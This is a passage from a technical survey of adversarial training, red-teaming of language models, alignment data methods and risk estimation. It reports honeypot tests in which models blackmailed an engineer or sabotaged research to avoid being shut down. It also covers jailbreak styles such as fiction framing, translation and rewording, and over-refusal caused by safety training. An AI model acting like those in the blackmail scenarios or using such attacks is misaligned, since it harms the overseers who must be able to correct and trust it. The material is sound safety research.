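where r is a refusal and p is the probability the model assigns to each answer. The term D measures how far the model's answers to ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how much that matters.

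Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but effectively not the size of the change δ. With no limit on size, a perfect search could turn any request into any other of the same length, so the choice of starting requests for training would hardly matter. That choice mattered a great deal in the experiments, so the search was probably far from perfect. Better coverage therefore also makes up for a weak search in practice.

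### The fidelity bound

The theoretical argument for DAT compares two averages of the worst-case loss. R is the average over natural requests that lead to harmful answers, and R′ is the average over requests from the generator. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the natural and generated requests for a given harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of requests.

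Suppose M is 1 and ε is 0.05. Turning one distribution into the other then means moving 5 percent of the probability, and each part moved can change the loss by at most 2. The two averages therefore differ by at most 0.1.

Nobody has measured ε for natural language. Small differences in the choice of each word add up over a whole request, so ε could be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative. The bound also applies to the generator's full output, whereas the team trained on 1,600 selected requests. R is an average, so a very rare wording could succeed every time while barely raising R.

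### Robustness and usefulness

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviors from a different benchmark. The table gives results in percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. An attack that made many attempts counted as successful if any of them worked. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Optimized text | Random scrambling | Generated requests | Any of five attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
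|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Internal changes to a fixed list | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Internal changes and text attacks (MixAT) | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Generated requests, no inner search | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Generated requests and internal changes (DAT) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

With either search or coverage alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88 percent of behaviors. Combining them reduced the figure to 36 percent, which is good evidence that the two errors are separate problems. On Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the figure was 18 percent for DAT, 75 percent for MixAT, and 93 percent for internal changes alone.

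However, the attack on which DAT beats its rivals uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training. MixAT did slightly better than DAT on the optimized text. The comparison also left out past-tense rewording and translation, the two failures that motivated DAT.

Variety in the generated requests helped only when the requests were effective. Training on 16 effective requests per behavior instead of one cut the success rate of generated attacks from 54 to 22 percent. When the model was trained on the 16 least effective requests, 61 percent of the attacks succeeded, more than with a single effective request. Filtering for effective requests therefore serves the same purpose as level selection in the maze experiments.

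DAT and the older adversarial methods all reduced the share of harmless prompts that the Llama model answered from 66 to about 46 percent. On Qwen, DAT reduced that share from 75 to 46 percent, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 86 to 82 percent.

A different team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), later included DAT in a wider comparison in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They scored answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness under seven attacks. On Llama 3, answers to translated requests scored 10.0 with the original model and 4.1 with DAT, but three methods that generate no new requests did nearly as well, scoring between 4.2 and 4.6. DAT helped less against requests disguised as programming tasks, lowering the score only from 22.3 to 19.0.

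### Attackers that repeat themselves

Another way to widen coverage is to train a second language model as the attacker. It rewrites harmful requests and earns a reward when the model under training, the defender, gives a harmful answer. But rewarding the attacker only for success does nothing to keep its attacks varied.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the source of this narrowing. In each round, an attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviors. Tava measured the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same behavior and divided it by the value before training. Letting the defender learn too delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. After 12 rounds, the ratio was 0.89 with a learning defender and 0.50 with a fixed one, and after 24 rounds the ratios were 0.55 and 0.52.

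Attacks that resembled earlier successes were about 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, so rewarding only success pushed the attacker toward what had already worked. By the end, more than 80 percent of its attacks in both versions began with the same four words. The reward plausibly explains this repetition, but each version had only one run, and Tava did not test a reward that also included variety.

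*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that a repetitive attacker also gives the defender fewer kinds of failure to learn from. Simulated robots trained against a single adversary had the same problem.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the range of attacks used in training matters. They trained one defender on harmful requests rewritten by an attacker that had to find its own attacks without seeing examples of known ones. They trained a second defender in the same way on attacks from one existing method. Averaged over five known attack methods, the first defender's harmfulness score was 43 percent lower than the original model's, and the second's was 29 percent lower. The second did well mainly against the method it had trained on.

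### Rewarding variety

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, reward the attacker for variety directly. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles, which gives 120 cells, and keep an archive of successful attacks. The archive's entropy H is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the cells. An attack earns an extra reward of

(H after adding the attack − H before) / (the largest increase any cell would give),

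or zero if the entropy falls. If three cells contain 6, 3 and 1 attacks, a new attack in the first earns 0, one in the second about 0.19, and one in the third 1. Attacks that fail earn half the extra reward. Changing the wording without changing the category or style earns nothing more.

The defender also practices on old attacks from the archive so that it does not forget how to refuse them. The algorithm estimates the chance that each attack would still work and favors those that probably would. It also sometimes rechecks attacks with uncertain estimates and gradually discounts old evidence. Prioritized level replay refreshed its scores for a similar reason.

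Yu and colleagues found that both parts were necessary. Without the reward for variety, the attacker covered only 35 percent of the grid. Without the old attacks, it covered 99 percent, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as with the full system.

The table compares DACE with MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender together but has neither of DACE's two parts. The results are percentages for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Neither defender had trained on the four attacks.

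| Test | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized text | 44 | 11 | 10 |
| Rewriting by another model | 44 | 25 | 18 |
| Attacker that builds up its own strategies | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| Attacks over several messages | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94 | 95 | 94 |

The fourth test is the most informative about unfamiliar situations, because the grid describes only single-message attacks. DACE still helped, but for 79 percent of the harmful behaviors, at least one of ten attack strategies worked. The MAGIC figures come from the MAGIC paper, so differences between the experiments may explain part of DACE's lead.

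A low attack success rate in training can be misleading because the attacker may have become weak. After 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against its own defender only 4 percent of the time. Against four models it had not trained with, it succeeded 14 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for an untrained attacker. DACE's attacker succeeded 68 percent of the time against those four models and 16 percent against MAGIC's defender.

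DACE's attacker used 88 percent of the grid's cells late in training, compared with 46 percent for MAGIC's, but it visited many of the additional cells only rarely, so the entropies were almost equal, at 3.46 and 3.38 out of a possible 4.79. A grid also covers only what its designers thought of. Harms outside the 12 categories are not in the level space, which is one reason some developers also train on broad ethical material.

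Chen and colleagues seek variety without a list of strategies. Earlier methods that alter a model's internal representation usually find one change at a time, often one that leads to a fixed harmful answer. Their method learns many changes together. It measures the average shift each change causes deeper in the network and makes that shift a column of a matrix. It then maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two identical shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2, so the objective favors changes with large, distinct effects. The outer step trains the model to refuse under all of these changes.

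On Llama 3, this method cut the harmfulness score for requests disguised as programming tasks to 8.3, compared with 19.0 for DAT. It scored lower than DAT on six of the seven attacks. A further experiment on Qwen used either all 512 learned changes or only the 64 least alike, and the two models were equally robust. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. But the only set smaller than 64 that they tested was a single change, so they would need to try 64 similar changes to separate the effects of variety and number.

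### The cost in harmless requests

How much over-refusal these methods appear to cause depends heavily on the test. The defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but it answered only 44 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It answered 96 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts about the privacy of public figures and 8 percent of those set in games or fiction.

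This pattern arose because the attacker had learned to hide harmful requests in fiction and role-play, so the defender learned to refuse requests framed that way. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this tradeoff as reasonable because most known attacks involve some kind of pretense. However, the defender is much less useful to someone writing a novel. It has again learned a proxy, the fictional setting, instead of the harm itself. Its score for general conversation also fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10.

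Chen and colleagues' method raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 5.6 to 12.5 percent on Qwen, from 10.0 to 19.5 percent on Llama and from 1.2 to 4.2 percent on Mistral. DAT's rates were higher on Qwen (15.4 percent) and Llama (27.4 percent) but lower on Mistral (3.3 percent). Chen and colleagues also trained their models on 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark, so the models might refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests more often.

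DACE increased refusals of harmless requests the least, with the share of XSTest prompts answered falling by at most 1.6 points on three models. Its defender loses reward for refusing a harmless request, and its attacker gains reward for rewriting harmless requests so that the defender refuses them. The defender is therefore trained against attacks that cause wrongful refusals as well as attacks that elicit harmful answers. That probably explains much of the difference, although the studies used different models and scoring.

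The balance is harder to set for a model that acts through software tools, because one task can contain both a legitimate job and a malicious instruction. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the defender +1 for acting safely and −1 otherwise, then another +1 for completing the legitimate part and −1 otherwise. They also give more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary between attempts. Like the learnability score for mazes, this reduces the influence of tasks the defender always fails.

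Under this reward, completing the job safely earns 2. Refusing the whole task earns 0, which discourages blanket refusal. Completing the job but obeying the malicious instruction also earns 0, so designers who consider that worse than a failed task need a larger penalty for it, as in the lava gridworld.

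## Broad data and failure-targeted data in aligning language models

Adversarial refusal training prepares a language model for users who ask for something harmful. A model that works as an agent, reading email or running programs for its user, can also do harm that nobody requested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Developers can respond by training on scenarios that resemble the failure or on broader material about good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, compares the two approaches.

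### Honeypot evaluations

The team measured its results with honeypot evaluations, which put a model in a staged situation where misconduct would help it reach its assigned goal. In one scenario, the model has the goal of serving American interests and handles email at an organization. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval, and is having an affair. The model could threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Other evaluations give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

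Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behavior of the Claude 4 models: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, other training had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so a scenario with an email account was outside the level space.

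They suggest that in such a gap the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. That text includes many science fiction stories about dangerous AI. This explanation fits a result from a scenario about cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

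The team first tried training directly against the failure. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, including some in which the model could advance its goal by sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved correctly. The misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though the training situations were very similar to the honeypots.

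Next they changed the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to work openly within established rules, to object loudly to unjust ones, and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

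Another training set contained no honeypots. In these conversations, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice. One user manages cybersecurity for a power grid, where any defensive measure that could affect more than 10 percent of the network needs human approval. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. The model declines to pick a number because the decision should involve the people who run the grid and perhaps its regulators. It suggests speeding up approvals and automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

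| Training set | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, bait not taken | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched training on the largest set of scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. On an automated assessment that covers a much wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on scenario sets of either size.

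Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on a single model. Training on near-copies of a test also makes a good score on that test less informative.

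### How much the answers mattered

For the advice conversations, Claude drafted each user's question and revised it to sound more realistic. It then wrote an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude models should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

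Skipping the revision of the questions gave a misalignment rate of 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Skipping the final rewriting of the answers gave a rate of 19 percent, barely below the 22 percent of a model with no additional training. The unrewritten set covered the same range of dilemmas, and its answers already followed instructions based on the constitution. Variety in the dilemmas therefore did little to reduce misalignment unless the answers were also very good.

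The advice had rewritten answers and the honeypot scenarios did not, so the advice could have done better because of its answers rather than its subject matter. The number of transcripts is a less likely explanation, because the team got similar results when it repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every set. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the answers to the honeypot scenarios in the same way and then compare the two sets on the broader assessment.

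Failure-targeted data also only partly resembles worst-case training. The team at Anthropic generated variations on one kind of failure it already knew about. Unlike in the experiments with walking robots, no adversary optimized the scenarios against the model, so they were not necessarily the ones it handled worst. The small improvement from 22 to 15 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much an adversarial search would have helped.

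One variant came a little closer to worst-case training. The researchers wrote an instruction to stop at nothing and do whatever it takes, which by itself made misconduct more likely. Placing it before well-behaved answers during training lowered the misalignment rate further. However, the researchers chose the instruction by hand and kept it the same throughout training.

### Tools that the model never needs

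Another experiment at Anthropic tested variety more directly. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or none. They added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for answering.

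Mixing in these altered tasks made the model improve faster on the honeypot evaluations, by a small but significant amount. The added tools resemble the random textures that helped a network find objects in real photographs, since they don't affect the right answer. But some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable, so the tasks became harder as well as more varied. The tools also made the tasks look more like the honeypots.

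### Rewards for beneficial traits

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested broad training data with a more controlled design in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used a language model to write conversations that each test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm. The conversations cover 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer, which determine the reward.

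In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes to make their lights look brighter for an important visitor. Most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots that are charging and includes a plan to undo it.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and standard tasks made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard tasks. The team compared the two models on 53 evaluations of deception, cheating on programming tasks, safety and health, which other researchers and OpenAI teams had built independently.

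The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of those, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Refusing more often does not explain the whole gain, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only cases where neither model refused were counted. It also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

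### Health conversations alone

Two further experiments varied the conversations and the reward separately. In one, the researchers used only health conversations for the extra 5 percent, rewarded beneficial behavior, and tested the model outside health. In the other, they kept the conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions.

| Conversations | Behavior rewarded | Evaluations with a significant gain |
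|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | 30 of 53 |
| Health only | Beneficial behavior | 14 of 19 |
| All domains | General helpfulness | 0 of 10 |

The model trained on health conversations did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. One evaluation consists of programming problems that the model can pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the added conversations were about programming. Training on the same conversations with rewards for beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven of the ten evaluations in the table's last row.

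The reward mattered more than the range of topics, just as the quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of dilemmas at Anthropic. If breadth were the main explanation, conversations from all the domains should have helped with either reward, and health conversations should have helped little in other domains, but neither happened. A situation in which honesty and pleasing the user conflict can teach honesty only if the reward favors honest answers.

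Breadth may still have contributed. The other 95 percent of the training data covered many kinds of tasks, and the health conversations may have varied in ways other than their topic. The table also doesn't show whether one domain works as well as twelve, because each row uses different evaluations.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the evaluations were. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a test of cheating in programming and a conversation about an invented medical source may both depend on a general tendency toward honesty. When they looked for such shared tendencies in the scores of many OpenAI models, a single underlying factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation between evaluations, compared with 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. This supports the idea of shared traits but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Training one trait may therefore do little for failures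 unrelated to it.

### Persistence under pressure

The team also tested whether the improvement survived an instruction to give misleading medical guidance, placed before health and mental health conversations. The baseline's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to be careful and helpful raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

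Fine-tuning is a stronger form of pressure because it changes the model itself. After the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a comparison model lost 0.46 points on questions about its goals and conduct, while the model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.07. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they lost 0.35 and 0.31 respectively. The beneficial-trait training therefore did little to stop the model from learning the bad advice, but the damage spread less to other behavior.

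However, the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have made a model just as resistant, so the result does not show that the beneficial traits were responsible. The experiment with harmful instructions is better evidence because its two models had the same amount of training.

### Documents about good behavior

Both companies have also tried to shape a model before it learns to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models, which have only been through pretraining, on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The models then learned the format of a conversation from ordinary chats. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These rates cover only blackmail, so they can't be compared with the averages in the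 earlier table.

Anthropic aimed for variety when generating the documents. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided these into several thousand subtypes. It wrote several documents for each subtype, and another instance of Claude edited them. Some documents criticized the constitution. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding more text kept helping up to the largest collection tried, about 350 million tokens, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

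A similar experiment at OpenAI had much weaker results. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026), in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They used documents that Tice and colleagues had published and a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on roughly 340 million tokens about AIs that choose the right action, and another on a similar amount about AIs that choose the wrong one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems.

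On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the model trained on documents about good behavior scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad behavior scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. On most conversational tests, these two models had similar scores, at least as high as those of the model trained on neither kind of document. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the one trained on documents about good behavior. On tests with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

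Korbak and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggest that text about AI misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model and so make good behavior easier to learn.

OpenAI used about as much text as Anthropic's larger collections contained, so quantity probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between right and wrong actions in safety scenarios, while many of Anthropic's discussed a whole set of principles. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, which might have added to the documents' effect. And blackmail, the behavior behind Anthropic's figures of 65 and 19 percent, was one of the few conversational tests where training on documents about good behavior helped OpenAI's model. The two results may conflict less than they seem to.

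### Different values from the same examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on documents might help even when a model also sees examples of the desired behavior. A model spec is a document, like Anthropic's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. The method trains a model first on many synthetic texts that discuss the spec, then on conversations that follow it.

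Their simplest experiment trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

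The cheese conversations fit two different goals, as did the game levels with the coin always at the far right. But a language model can learn the intended reason from text, without changing the examples. For this to work, developers need to know the right reason and state it well, since the same method taught the second copy a different value just as readily.

Li and colleagues also ran a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short exchanges without tools. Training on both documents and conversations reduced the misalignment rate from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With far more of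 these conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both methods brought its misalignment rate close to zero.

This success doesn't show that breadth alone is enough, because the documents targeted the motives behind the failure, even though the conversations were very different from the test. The spec directly addressed fear of termination and the temptation to protect one's goals by any means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage a calm attitude toward replacement.

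The team also compared three versions of a spec, all with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and a third added more detailed rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions lowered the misalignment rate. Reasons worked better than detailed rules against one fault, in which the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20 percent of cases with only the five rules, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the reasons.

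Varied training data did not reliably help guard models either. These are separate classifiers that check conversations for misconduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that training one guard model on six kinds of failure helped it recognize some unfamiliar kinds, such as scheming. But on most kinds, it did about as well as a group of guard models each trained on one of the six.

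### Giving more weight to the worst domain

Developers have also applied a worst-case objective to the mix of text in pretraining. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) trained a small reference model on the usual mix of sources, such as web pages, books and code. It then trained a second small model, repeatedly adding weight to the sources on which this model predicted text worse than the reference did. This gap resembles regret, with the reference's performance used in place of the best attainable result. Weighting sources by difficulty alone worked less well, perhaps because some text is hard for any model to predict. The average weights raised the share of one collection of web text from 11 to 61 percent. With these weights, a model about 30 times larger answered questions 6.5 percentage points more accurately than with the usual mix, and matched the usual mix's accuracy in 2.6 times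 fewer steps. Later results are mixed. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with this method predicted text better than models trained on an equal mix of sources in only three of six settings, and much worse in two. On SlimPajama, a large public dataset, the method was slightly worse than an equal mix in *Aioli* but clearly better in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026). *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it improved on the same dataset's default proportions. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, instead trained many small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would give the lowest average error over a range of tasks (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Olmix*).

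## What test results predict about unanticipated situations

Before releasing a system, developers have to predict from test results how it will behave in use. They can make three kinds of prediction. An estimated failure rate applies to situations drawn from a known distribution. A bound applies to every situation in a stated set, however often each one occurs. An extrapolation applies to situations outside both the distribution and the set, so developers need a further reason to expect the system to behave there as it did in the tests.

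If engineers estimate that the warehouse robot falls on 1 in 10,000 trips across floors like those in the simulator, they would expect about 100 falls in a million trips. If they could also prove that the chance of a fall is at most 1 in 100 on any floor in the level space, they would expect at most 10,000 falls on average in a million trips. This second prediction is much weaker, but it still holds if wet floors are ten times as common as the engineers assumed. Neither figure applies to the mat that slides underfoot.

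### Failures that random tests miss

Even the failure rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare. If the robot fails once in 10,000 uses on average, it has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but it would still fail about 100 times in a million uses. From 1,000 passed tests alone, the engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. They would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure at the true rate.

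Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth releasing.

An adversarial search can find a failure much sooner than random testing, but it does not show how often the failure will occur. For example, the learned attacks on walking robots used sequences of pushes that might almost never occur by chance. A search that finds no failure is also weaker evidence than a proof, because a better search might find one.

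Uesato and colleagues designed a search that can also help to estimate a frequency. They used a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall. Chance determines the starting conditions, which are the shape of the track or the humanoid's posture. The search works as follows:

1. While the agent trains, record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
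2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat until the agent fails.

Agents fail often early in training, so the second network has many failures to learn from. The finished humanoid agents rarely failed. Random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes over five agents to find a failure, while the guided search needed 33. For the car, the medians, also over five agents, were 1,000 and 5. Random testing would need more episodes than the agent's entire training to have a 95 percent chance of finding one humanoid failure.

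The team used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They ran more tests where failure seemed likely, then gave each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose one floor in 1,000 has an oil patch, and the robot falls on a tenth of those floors and nowhere else, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If half of 1,000 tests use oily floors, the robot will fall about 50 times. Oily floors are 500 times as common in the tests as in the warehouse, so each fall counts as 1/500. The estimate is 50/500 = 0.1 falls per 1,000 trips, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

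For the humanoid, this method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, while random testing took 510,000. The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank them. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

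The weights are correct only if the engineers know how common each situation is. If oil patches become ten times as common, the failure rate rises tenfold. The method also relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If it fails in a new way to which the second network assigns a low probability, an estimate from a limited number of tests will often be too low.

### Rare answers from language models

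A language model's answers also depend on chance, so the same request may get a different response each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. For the single-answer results, the model always chose the most likely next word.

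| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of safe requests would appear in the last column. The exact figures are therefore reliable only if the judge was very accurate, although the low figure for Olmo suggests that judging errors cannot explain all of the results.

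Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal representation of the text. They sampled answers from that version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

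Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the other wordings users will choose.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small sample of requests to predict how dangerous the most dangerous request in a larger set would be. They defined a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model responds with a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. The highest p tends to rise as the number of requests, n, grows. They found that −log p for the most dangerous request roughly follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by about the same factor.

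Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same ratio again gives a forecast for 10,000 requests of 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, a probability of about 1 in 460. For 100,000 requests, the forecast is 1.78, a probability of about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

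The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in the probability itself was below 2 percentage points.

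A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the sample. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the ten highest scores. The most dangerous requests in a sample were more informative about rare failures than the typical ones.

In a smaller experiment that used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether any request would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts were less useful for deciding which of two models should write the test requests. Choosing based on the forecasts was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice.

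All these forecasts use a small sample to predict results in a larger one from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start making different kinds of requests, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. They also compare their method with adversarial search, which can find failures too rare to occur in use and can miss others because it searches the wrong kinds of input.

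### Image classifiers on new photographs

Image classifiers provide some of the broadest evidence on extrapolation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, on images collected separately from the training data. These included video frames, objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

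Every model scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test. Among 78 models with no special training for robustness, however, the original score almost perfectly predicted the new one. Taori and colleagues used this trend to separate robustness from general accuracy. They defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy the trend predicts from the original test.

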